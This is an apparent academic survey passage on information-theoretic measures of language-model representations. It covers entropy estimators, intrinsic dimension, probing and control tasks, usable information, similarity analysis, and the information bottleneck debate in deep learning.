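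Soft entropy also measures angles from the origin without first subtracting the average vector. If all the vectors share a large common component, they point in similar directions and the entropy is low, even if they differ clearly from one another. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) compared the last-token vectors of different texts and found an average cosine of about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B and about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A lower soft entropy for Pythia could therefore come from the common component alone.

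### Matrix-based entropy and other spectral measures

Much recent work on language models uses "entropy" to mean a different quantity. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) collect the vectors as the rows of a matrix Z and compute ZZᵀ, the table of dot products between all pairs. Its eigenvalues λᵢ measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing them by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the matrix-based entropy, in its most common form, is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero if all the vectors lie along one line through the origin, and log N for N vectors of equal length at right angles. Skean and colleagues apply it to the token vectors of a single text ("prompt entropy") or to the average vectors of many texts ("dataset entropy").

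Matrix-based entropy measures how many directions the vectors use, which differs from how well they can be told apart. If two equally likely inputs map to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the vector identifies the input perfectly, so the mutual information I(X;Z) is 1 bit. But the matrix-based entropy is zero, because both vectors lie on one line. Skean and colleagues suggest that matrix-based entropy can serve as an upper limit on I(X;Z), though this example shows that the limit doesn't always hold.

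Long vectors also dominate entropy estimates based on eigenvalues. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced a sharp fall in entropy in the middle layers to the token that marks the start of the text, whose vector can become thousands of times longer than in earlier layers. They proved that the largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of this vector, and entropy is low when one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. If 512 vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their entropy is 9 bits. If one becomes 1,000 times longer, the entropy falls to about 0.01 bits, although the other 511 have not changed. Soft entropy would give the long vector the same weight as each of the others.

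Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing the feed-forward step's contribution to the marker's vector in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. The entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. This shows that entropy can fall without any loss of information about the other words. Skean and colleagues had interpreted the fall in the middle layers as the model filtering out information.

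Other spectral measures summarise the same directions differently. RankMe is also the exponential of an entropy, but its shares come from singular values, the square roots of the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which give the largest directions less weight than the eigenvalues would. α-ReQ fits a curve in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α means that fewer directions dominate. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that RankMe does not assume such a curve. Unlike RankMe, α-ReQ does not change with the model's width, according to *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025). *Spectral Lens* (2026) recommends reporting the whole spectrum, or at least several summaries of it, because a few directions often dominate language models' vectors.

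### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where points lie within a larger space. A curved sheet of paper in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 2. The usual estimators work because a point's near neighbours lie at increasingly similar distances as the dimension grows. If the nearest neighbour is at distance T₁ and the second nearest at T₂, a simple estimate is 1/ln(T₂/T₁). When the second neighbour is 10% farther away than the first, the estimate is about 10, and when it is 1% farther, about 100. The TwoNN method uses these two neighbours, while GRIDE also compares more distant ones.

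Schulte and Rügamer argue that such estimates do not measure the intrinsic dimension of a network's representations. They prove that a function never increases intrinsic dimension if it cannot stretch distances by more than a fixed factor, and the layers of most networks are functions of this kind. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of all three language models they tested. They also point out that a finite vocabulary produces only separate points, whose exact dimension is zero.

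The estimates rise because the distances to near and far neighbours, T₁ and T₂, grow by similar amounts. If they go from 1 and 2 to 11 and 12, the estimate goes from 1.4 to 11.5. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates change across layers in much the same way as matrix-based entropy, and suggest interpreting both as measures of how variance is spread over directions.

The estimate also depends on how many neighbours the estimator considers. Osman and colleagues took 10,000 noun vectors and varied the number of different nouns among them. If each noun has more vectors than this number of neighbours, a vector's neighbours can all be the same noun, and the estimate reflects how context changes that noun's vector. Otherwise, the neighbours include other nouns, and the estimate reflects the variety of nouns. With 128 neighbours, this change begins at about 78 nouns (10,000/128). Changing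 only the sample can therefore move the estimate from something like variation to something like the entropy of all the vectors.

The measures also respond differently to simple changes in the vectors:

| Change | Binning by dimension | Soft entropy | Matrix-based entropy | Intrinsic dimension from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every vector's length | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate all the vectors | Can change | Same on average | Same | Same |
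| Stretch one axis | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Add one fixed vector to all | Same | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Lengthen a single vector | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |

One measure can therefore fall while another rises, so "compression" has a definite meaning only when the measure is specified.

### Averaging over layers

Conklin and colleagues compute soft entropy for each layer and report the average across layers. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), which applies the estimator outside language modelling, does the same. The average is convenient for comparing models of different depths, but it hides differences between layers. For example, a three-layer model with entropies of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 has the same average as one with 0.7 in every layer.

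Real models differ in this way, at least in matrix-based entropy. Skean and colleagues found a marked dip in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, while BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. In *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts high, drops sharply and then rises to a peak around layer 27. The position of a dip can matter to what the vectors are useful for. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors separated meanings cleanly only in later layers, after the entropy had begun to rise again.

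The average also doesn't measure the entropy of all the layers together, although the thesis describes a model's hidden state as a single variable distributed across layers. If two layers each have 1 bit of entropy, the average is 1 bit whether the second repeats the first or is independent of it. The combined entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 2 bits in the second.

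## How the approach differs from probing and other methods

Variation and regularity describe the vectors that go with a given label, such as a part of speech. Most researchers who study a model's representations instead train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe succeeds on new text, the vectors must contain information about the label. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers to tell from brain activity what a person is looking at. Several groups applied it to neural networks around 2016.

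### Training a probe

To probe for parts of speech, a researcher takes text that people have tagged, runs it through the model without changing the model's parameters, and records the vector of each word at one layer. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the vectors and tests it on the rest. The simplest probe is linear. For each tag, it has a list of weights w and a constant b, and it gives the tag the score w·z + b, where z is the word's vector. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron is more flexible because it first passes the vector through one or more hidden layers of its own.

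Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a linear probe and a perceptron with a hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict part-of-speech tags from the first contextual layer of ELMo. The training data had 39,832 sentences and used 45 tags. On held-out sentences, the linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and the perceptron 97.3%. These scores alone don't establish that ELMo represents parts of speech, because a probe with so much training data can also learn the task itself. Even if the vectors only identified each word, the probe could memorise that "of" is a preposition and that "table" is usually a noun.

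### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in all sentences. "Table", for example, might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognise the words and memorise their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The perceptron scored 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points, and the linear probe scored 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. Shrinking the perceptron's hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, but lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

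Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. If so, control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe, because a probe can memorise separate tags only for words whose vectors differ. A layer that separates words clearly makes the control task easier, which lowers selectivity.

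*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which by that standard made it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that random tags do not isolate what the probe itself has learned.

Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt the random labels to test for a shortcut they suspect the probe is using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run recovers the correct answer. Copying early states works more often than copying late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels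 among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis score higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, a tag to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 bits for 0.99. But Bob starts without a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits he needs to obtain one.

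In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe, at log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, each. Both then train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses it to send the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. The total is small if a probe can learn the tags from a few examples. The variational code instead includes the probe's weights in the message, with fewer bits for weights that need little precision. Voita and Titov found that the two codes gave similar results. These are the accuracies of a standard probe on ELMo and the lengths of the variational code, in thousands of bits:

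| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On the fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but it needed far more bits to encode the random tags. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases and description length in none.

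The length of the online code also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In a second set of experiments, a probe on the first contextual layer reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained ELMo and 95.7% with a version whose weights above the word vectors were random. The online code was about 50% longer for the random version. Code lengths depend on the amount of data, so they are only comparable between representations of the same text.

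### Perfect probes and usable information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to restraining probes at all. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information I(S;Z) between the tag S and the vector Z. A probe's average loss in bits is at least H(S|Z), the uncertainty about the tag that remains once the vector is known. Subtracting this loss from H(S), the uncertainty without the vector, therefore gives a lower limit on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter limit. On this view, a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available, whether or not it memorises.

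Two words in different sentences almost never have exactly the same vector, so in principle each vector identifies its whole sentence. The vector then contains as much information about the tag as the sentence does, and so does the vector at every other layer with this property. A perfect probe would therefore measure only how much information sentences contain about tags, which is a property of the language and not of the model. According to Ivanova and colleagues, neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough decoder could find objects in the signals from the eye even though the retina does not recognise objects.

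Real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues tested multilingual BERT in eleven languages against fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In English, the probe reduced uncertainty about the part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, BERT left 0.13 bits more uncertainty than fastText, although a BERT vector in principle also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. Their experiments therefore measured both how much information there was and how easily a probe could extract it, and they recommend formally defining ease of extraction as the next step.

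Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. They fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the usable information from vector to label as

I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z).

H_V(S) is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that predictors in V can reach without seeing the vector, and H_V(S|Z) is the lowest they can reach when they see it. The difference between the two is the usable information, which equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but almost none of it is usable without the key. Decryption increases the usable information but not the mutual information, which no computation can increase. Similarly, a deeper layer can have more usable information about grammar than the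 layers below it.

In the additive square for Ann and Bob, a linear probe can read the verb from the second coordinate, so the linearly usable information is 1 bit. In the swapped square, the two corners for "sings" are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the corners for "runs" and the linearly usable information is zero. A linear probe therefore detects a difference relevant to generalisation that mutual information and the mapping measures miss when each corner is a bin. Rotating the squares does not change this result.

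The answer still depends on the choice of V. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives this choice from a symmetry. If two models with the same number of final-layer dimensions always give identical output scores, then under mild conditions their final vectors differ only by an invertible linear transformation and possibly a shift. A family of probes should therefore work equally well for both. Lee and Kondor prove that if the family also has finitely many adjustable coefficients, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree-1 family. A degree-2 probe solves the swapped square, because x + y − 2xy is 1 for "runs" and 0 for "sings". In Pythia models, degree-2 probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points on a task about agreement between tokens.

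### Decoding and encoding

In neuroscience, a decoder is a model that predicts the label from the activity, and an encoder predicts the activity from the label. Ivanova and colleagues note that nearly all probes of neural networks have been decoders. A decoder can succeed by using only a small part of the vector, but an encoder has to predict the whole vector, so its errors show how much of it the label leaves unexplained.

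An example shows what we can learn from each direction. Suppose three models place the vectors for two equally common labels, a and b, in eight bins along a line, numbered 1 to 8. In the first model, all of a label's vectors are at a single point. In the second, each label's vectors are spread evenly over four adjacent bins. In the third, they are spread evenly over every other bin.

| | Single points | Two blocks | Alternating |
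|---|---|---|---|
| Bins for a | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Bins for b | 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Accuracy of the best possible probe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the best single cut-off | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of all vectors | 1 bit | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Variation | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Variance explained by the label | 100% | 76% | 5% |

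A flexible probe predicts the label perfectly in all three models, and the mutual information is 1 bit in each. Variation distinguishes the first model from the other two. Once the label is known, the vector in the first model is fixed, but in the other two it can still be in any of four bins. This gives 2 bits of variation, which must come from the context. A probe for the label does not detect these bits, and a second probe could find them only if the researcher guessed which property of the context to look for. Variation includes them whatever the property is, but does not show which property it is.

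A linear probe on a single line is a cut-off, so it separates the blocks but not the alternating bins. Variation is 2 bits in both models, because entropy over bins ignores which bins are neighbours. The last row of the table is the score of a simple encoder that predicts each label's average position. This score depends on distance, so it differs in all three models. Description length can also respond to spread. For a probe that learns each bin separately, the first vector in a new bin adds 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits in the first model and 8 bits in the others.

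Xu and colleagues prove that the variance explained by a linear regression, before it is converted to a percentage, is a special case of usable information. A linear encoder therefore measures usable information from label to vector, while a probe measures it from vector to label. Usable information can differ greatly between the two directions, whereas mutual information is the same in both.

Encoders are most useful for comparing two sets of labels. If both sets can be decoded equally well from the vectors, the one that explains more of the vectors is probably closer to what the system represents. Ivanova and colleagues warn that richer sets have an unfair advantage, since a set that lists every letter of every word would almost certainly explain more than one that lists parts of speech. The same caution applies when trigrams explain more of a model's vectors than tokens do.

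### Probing without a trained probe

Conklin describes the mapping measures as "a non-parametric approach to probing". This is accurate for regularity, which with frequency weights estimates I(S;Z), the quantity Pimentel and colleagues think probing should estimate. Variation goes beyond a probe for the same label because it measures how much representations still vary when the label is fixed.

Conklin's main practical argument against probing is the compute needed to train a second model. A single linear probe needs little, but the total multiplies across labels, layers and stages of training, and Voita and Titov's online code needs about ten training runs for each combination of label and layer. Conklin and colleagues also argue that probing, like behavioural testing, is removed from the representations. This criticism is fair for behavioural tests but not for probes, which take the vectors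 as input.

The measures require no training, but they still involve the kind of choices that make probes hard to interpret. A researcher has to choose the bins, or the number of reference points and the temperature, and these choices determine which differences between vectors affect the result. For instance, at a high temperature, soft entropy understates the information in two vectors that a linear probe would tell apart perfectly. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the estimator is itself a restricted observer, and its restrictions are harder to identify than a probe's.

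Researchers test probes on new data, which helps them avoid mistaking chance patterns for information. The mapping measures lack this safeguard because researchers calculate them from the same vectors the measures describe. If they randomly assign one of 45 tags to each of 10,000 vectors in 100 ordinary bins, the estimated mutual information will average roughly 0.3 bits, although the true value is zero. They can measure this error by shuffling the labels and repeating the estimate, much as they would use a control task for a probe.

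Lee and Kondor's result implies that variation in the final layer cannot by itself determine how well a model generalises. Stretching the final vectors along one axis, and adjusting the weights applied to them to match, leaves the model's outputs and the accuracy of linear probes unchanged, but it can change soft entropy and with it variation. Two models could therefore generalise identically and still differ in variation. Variation and generalisation may still correlate among models trained in similar ways.

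Like probes, the measures need labels. A linear probe also gives a direction for each tag, which a researcher can inspect or remove from the vectors. The measures do not identify directions, so a variation of 0.85 does not show where in the vector the variation lies.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by the distances between their responses to the same inputs. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard procedure. The researcher gives both models the same sentences and, for each model, computes the distance between every pair of sentence vectors, usually as 1 minus their correlation. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The procedure requires no labels or training, and the two models' vectors can have different numbers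 of dimensions.

The second list can also come from a hypothesis, such as that the Ann and Bob sentences lie farther apart the more words they differ in. The four sentences form six pairs, two of which differ in two words and the rest in one. With straight-line distances, the additive square has a correlation of 1 with this hypothesis, and the swapped square has a correlation of −0.5. Similarity analysis, like a linear probe, therefore distinguishes two mappings that score the same on the entropy measures.

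*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) applies such hypotheses to word embeddings at successive stages of training. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) tests one hypothesis that a model's vectors are close together for contexts with related meanings, and another that they are close only for contexts with the same output label. Pairs of contexts with the same label could make both hypotheses look right, so the paper recomputes the score for meaning without them.

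A single score hides much of this detail. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* points out that two models can place the same sentences far apart but have different nearest neighbours for each sentence. The number of pairwise distances also grows with the square of the sample size. Comparing 10,000 vectors takes about 50 million distances, while soft entropy with 100 reference points needs 1 million cosines.

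Similarity also depends on the observer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that representations can look different to a rigid observer and identical to a more flexible one. For example, a non-linear function can move every sentence in the additive square to its place in the swapped square, but no rotation can.

Almudévar and Ortega also analyse model stitching, which feeds one model's vectors through a fitted connection into the later layers of another. If the combined model performs as well as the second model did on its own, the first model's vectors contain what those layers need for the task. The second model's vectors may still lack what the first model's later layers need, so they recommend stitching in both directions. They prove that two representations with the same information about the input support every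 task computed from it equally well, but that equal performance on a task doesn't imply the same information. The two models can discard different details that are irrelevant to the task, which would show up as a difference in variation.

### Features, circuits and behaviour

Sparse autoencoders supply directions, which the mapping measures do not. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary that may contain many thousands. Training needs no labels. Afterwards, researchers read the texts that activate a direction and try to name the feature it stands for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters.

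The same survey lists several failures of sparse autoencoders. Some directions are never active, some duplicate each other, a single feature can split into several, and retraining from a different random start can produce different features. Conklin and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as unsupervised probes, and observe that this kind of work often looks for one-to-one links between features and parts of a model. Variation and disentanglement measure how far a mapping departs from one-to-one, without identifying the features.

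In circuit analysis, researchers pick one behaviour and work out which attention heads and feed-forward units produce it. Barez and colleagues give examples such as induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and small networks that add numbers. A complete circuit explains how a model reaches an answer, which no summary of its vectors can do. But each analysis covers only one behaviour, while the mapping measures describe all the vectors in a sample of text.

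Measuring a model's vectors can show that they encode a property, but cannot show that the model uses it. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a property at random into half of a dataset. A probe could decode the property even though it was irrelevant to the model's task. Regularity would be above zero for such a property too. This distinction is central to *Representation with a Capital 'r'* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024), which argues that similarity analysis and encoding models establish only that a system encodes something. It proposes that researchers specify how the system reads the information out and test this by disturbing it.

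Such a causal intervention often starts with a probe, which finds a pattern linked to a label. Researchers then delete or alter the pattern and check whether the output changes as expected. Even a positive result has limits because, as Ivanova and colleagues explain, deleting part-of-speech information from an early layer may harm a model whose grammatical processing happens several layers later. Still, only interventions can expose cases where a model's most prominent representations give a misleading picture of its computation.

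Behavioural tests need no access to the vectors. To test grammar, researchers can check whether a model gives "The keys to the cabinet are" a higher probability than "The keys to the cabinet is". These tests measure generalisation directly, so every claim that a property of the vectors matters for generalisation ultimately depends on them. But they reveal little about the mapping. Lee and Kondor's theorem shows that the output scores for all inputs would determine the final vectors up to a linear change and a shift, whereas a test covers only a few inputs and gives no information about the layers below.

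| Method | What it needs | What it trains | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Vectors and labels | A classifier | How well a label is recoverable and, if linear, in which direction | Spread within a label; use by the model |
| Encoding model | Vectors and labels | A regression | How much of the vectors a set of labels explains | Patterns outside the regression; use by the model |
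| Mapping measures | Vectors and labels | Nothing | Spread within labels and overlap between them | Directions; rules for combining parts; use by the model |
| Similarity analysis | Vectors for shared inputs, plus a second model or a hypothesis | Nothing | Whether the same inputs lie close together | Local detail; use by the model |
| Sparse autoencoder | Vectors | An autoencoder | Candidate features and their directions | Whatever the reconstruction loses; use by the model |
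| Circuit analysis | The model's components and one behaviour | Nothing, or a simplified replacement model | The steps of one computation | Other behaviours |
| Causal intervention | A running model and a pattern to alter | Often a probe | Whether altering the vectors changes the output | How later layers process the information |
| Behavioural test | Texts and outputs | Nothing | What the model gets right or wrong | How the vectors are arranged |

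## What information theory predicts

The information bottleneck, a theory from 1999, predicts how training should shape a mapping, whereas the measures and methods covered so far only describe the mapping. The theory holds that a good representation keeps the information in the input that helps predict the output and discards the rest. Conklin and colleagues base their 2026 account of language models on it. Researchers had already disputed for years whether the theory fits small networks, and a 2025 theorem that language models lose no information about their input appears to contradict it.

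### Rate, distortion and relevance

Shannon's rate-distortion theory deals with lossy compression, which allows some error. The rate is the number of bits used for each item, and the distortion is the average error. The theory gives the lowest possible rate for each level of distortion. For example, sending a long series of fair coin tosses without error takes 1 bit per toss. If 11% of the results can be wrong, half a bit per toss is enough.

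Which errors matter depends on the purpose. MP3 files omit sounds that people cannot hear, but a recording for bats would have to keep them. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and co-workers proposed defining relevance through a second variable, the output Y that someone wants to predict. The best representation Z of an input X is then the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z).

Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) the complexity of the representation and I(Y;Z) its expressivity. They avoid the usual name for I(Y;Z), accuracy, because it also means the share of correct answers on a task. The number β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of expressivity is worth.

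Suppose the four sentences about Ann and Bob are equally likely, and the output depends only on the verb.

| What Z records | Complexity | Expressivity | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| The subject | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| The verb | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| Subject and verb | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |

Recording only the verb gives the lowest value. If β is below 1, recording nothing is best, because expressivity, I(Y;Z), can never exceed complexity, I(X;Z), here. By the data processing inequality, if Z is computed from X alone, so that Y is related to Z only through X, then I(Y;Z) cannot exceed either I(X;Z) or I(X;Y). As β grows, the best representation approaches one that keeps everything X reveals about Y.

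The theory also predicts which inputs should share a representation. In an optimal mapping,

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An input therefore tends to go to representations that predict nearly the same outputs as the input itself does. Two inputs with identical output probabilities are treated identically, however different they look. For a language model, this means that two contexts with the same possible continuations, equally likely in both, should have the same representation.

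The information plane has complexity on its horizontal axis and expressivity on its vertical axis, and each layer of a network is a point in it. The optimal representations for all values of β form a curve called the frontier, and no representation can lie above it.

### The two phases of training

Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the theory to deep networks in 2015. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training has a fitting phase, in which the layers gain information about the output, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which they lose information about the input. They believed this loss largely explains why deep networks avoid overfitting, or learning accidental features of the training examples.

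Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 small networks to assign a yes-or-no label to inputs of 12 binary digits, using 85% of the 4,096 possible inputs. The layers had between 2 and 12 neurons, and each neuron applied the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To measure information, the researchers divided this range into 30 bins and treated each combination of bins across a layer as one value of Z. The layers' information about the label rose during the first few hundred passes through the data, and their information about the input then fell over thousands more.

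They attributed the fall to noise in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which computes each update from a random sample of the examples. After about 350 passes through the examples, the average update had become small compared with how much updates varied from sample to sample. From then on, they argued, the weights move randomly among settings with low error, which removes details of the input that aren't needed to predict the output.

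When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed much of the information about the label, which complicates the link between compression and generalisation. They measured the information plane only on synthetic tasks. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they examined only the updates, although Conklin and colleagues cite them as having confirmed the two phases there.

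### Activation functions and compression

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the compression phase with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Information about the input rose throughout training in all the ReLU layers. Larger networks trained on MNIST also showed compression with tanh but not with ReLU.

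A single neuron can explain the difference between tanh and ReLU. Suppose it multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight w and applies tanh, and a researcher sorts the results into 30 bins. When w is small, the results are all close to zero and share a few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When w is very large, almost all the results are close to −1 or 1 and fall in the two outermost bins, so the measured information drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive results keep spreading as w grows. A tanh network whose weights grow during training can therefore appear to compress, whether or not this helps it generalise.

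Saxe and colleagues also tested whether random sampling of training examples causes compression, and whether compression helps networks generalise. Networks compressed just as much when every update used all the training examples, so random sampling was not the cause. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but overfitted. Networks without activation functions did not compress, and they generalised well in one setting but badly in another.

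Another of their experiments does support part of the theory, that a network can discard information it does not need. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. The network's total information about the input did not fall, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. This fall happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a later phase.

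According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a response on the review site OpenReview said that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". In the published version of their paper, Saxe and colleagues responded by repeating the comparison with two other estimators and by computing the information exactly in linear networks, assuming a fixed amount of noise.

*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) later showed that ReLU networks can compress. It measured information using bins that adapt to the range of the neurons' values. Some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, and an average over 50 networks showed no distinct phases. ELU, Swish and a centred version of softplus, which also have no upper limit, compressed on average, though less than tanh. The activation function affects the measurements, but saturation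 is not the only cause of compression.

### Binned entropy measures clustering

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) identified a more basic problem. In a network without noise, each input always produces the same vector. With an activation function such as tanh, different inputs produce different vectors for almost all weights, so the vector identifies the input. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X;Z) is therefore exactly 12 bits in every layer throughout training. The measured values changed only because several vectors could share a bin. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves moved up towards 12 bits and flattened.

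To make the information about the input a quantity that can change, they added a little random noise to every neuron during both training and measurement. The information then depends on how far apart the vectors are compared with the noise. They illustrate this with one tanh neuron and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. As the weight grows, the four outputs first separate, which gives close to 2 bits. The outputs for −3, −1 and 1 then converge near −1. If they become impossible to tell apart, 0.81 bits remain, which is exactly the information needed to identify the class.

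In larger networks, information also fell when the vectors of inputs from the same class clustered together, and binned entropy followed the same trend. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier experiments had measured clustering. Those measurements are therefore meaningful, but they don't show that the network has lost information.

Clustering also did not guarantee better generalisation. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a second version of the tanh network with its weights constrained to keep the neurons from saturating. The unconstrained network compressed and reached 97% accuracy on test data, but its test loss began to rise after about 3,200 passes. The constrained network barely compressed, yet it reached 98% and its test loss did not rise in this way. Two networks do not establish a general rule, but they show that compression is not necessary for good generalisation.

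Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the choice of bins by using neurons that output only 0 or 1. Ten such neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, few enough to estimate their entropy from 10,000 images. Twenty have about a million, so the estimate approaches log₂ N, the highest value N samples can give, whatever the network does. Nothnagel and Geiger argue that this makes several earlier information planes unreliable.

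Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks and measured how far I(X;Z) fell from its highest point to the end of training. The fall exceeded 25% in a large majority of experiments. However, the highest point was often the first pass, when random weights produce random patterns, so this is weaker evidence for two phases than it may seem. They then compared final complexity with accuracy among networks of the same design. On MNIST, the rank correlation was −0.76 for one design, where more compressed networks tended to be more accurate, and 0.78 for another, where they tended to be less accurate. Their explanation is that a representation can become simpler by losing either irrelevant details or information that the task requires; complexity alone does not show which was lost.

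### The theory applied to transformers

Language models differ from these classifiers in ways that make either side's conclusions hard to apply to them. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that residual connections, which add each layer's corrections to the existing vector, tend to inhibit compression, and that researchers have found very rich information even in late layers. It adds that training does not guarantee an optimal bottleneck, so a model may lose relevant information, keep irrelevant information, or both.

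*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) applies the objective to a summary of all the tokens so far. With a small β, the best summary is short and may lose predictive information, while a large β favours keeping more of the context. The paper treats the summary's content separately from its use. Good predictions require a summary that retains the relevant context, but a model with an ideal summary can still predict badly if the final prediction step uses it inaccurately or if small errors in the attention weights change the output too much.

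Conklin and colleagues report that estimated complexity rises and then falls during the pretraining of OLMo2 7B. Saturating tanh neurons cannot directly explain this result, because soft entropy ignores the length of vectors and so does not change when they are stretched uniformly. But Goldfeld and colleagues' explanation still applies, because vectors that move closer together in direction lower the estimate even if they all remain distinct.

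### Different prompts, different vectors

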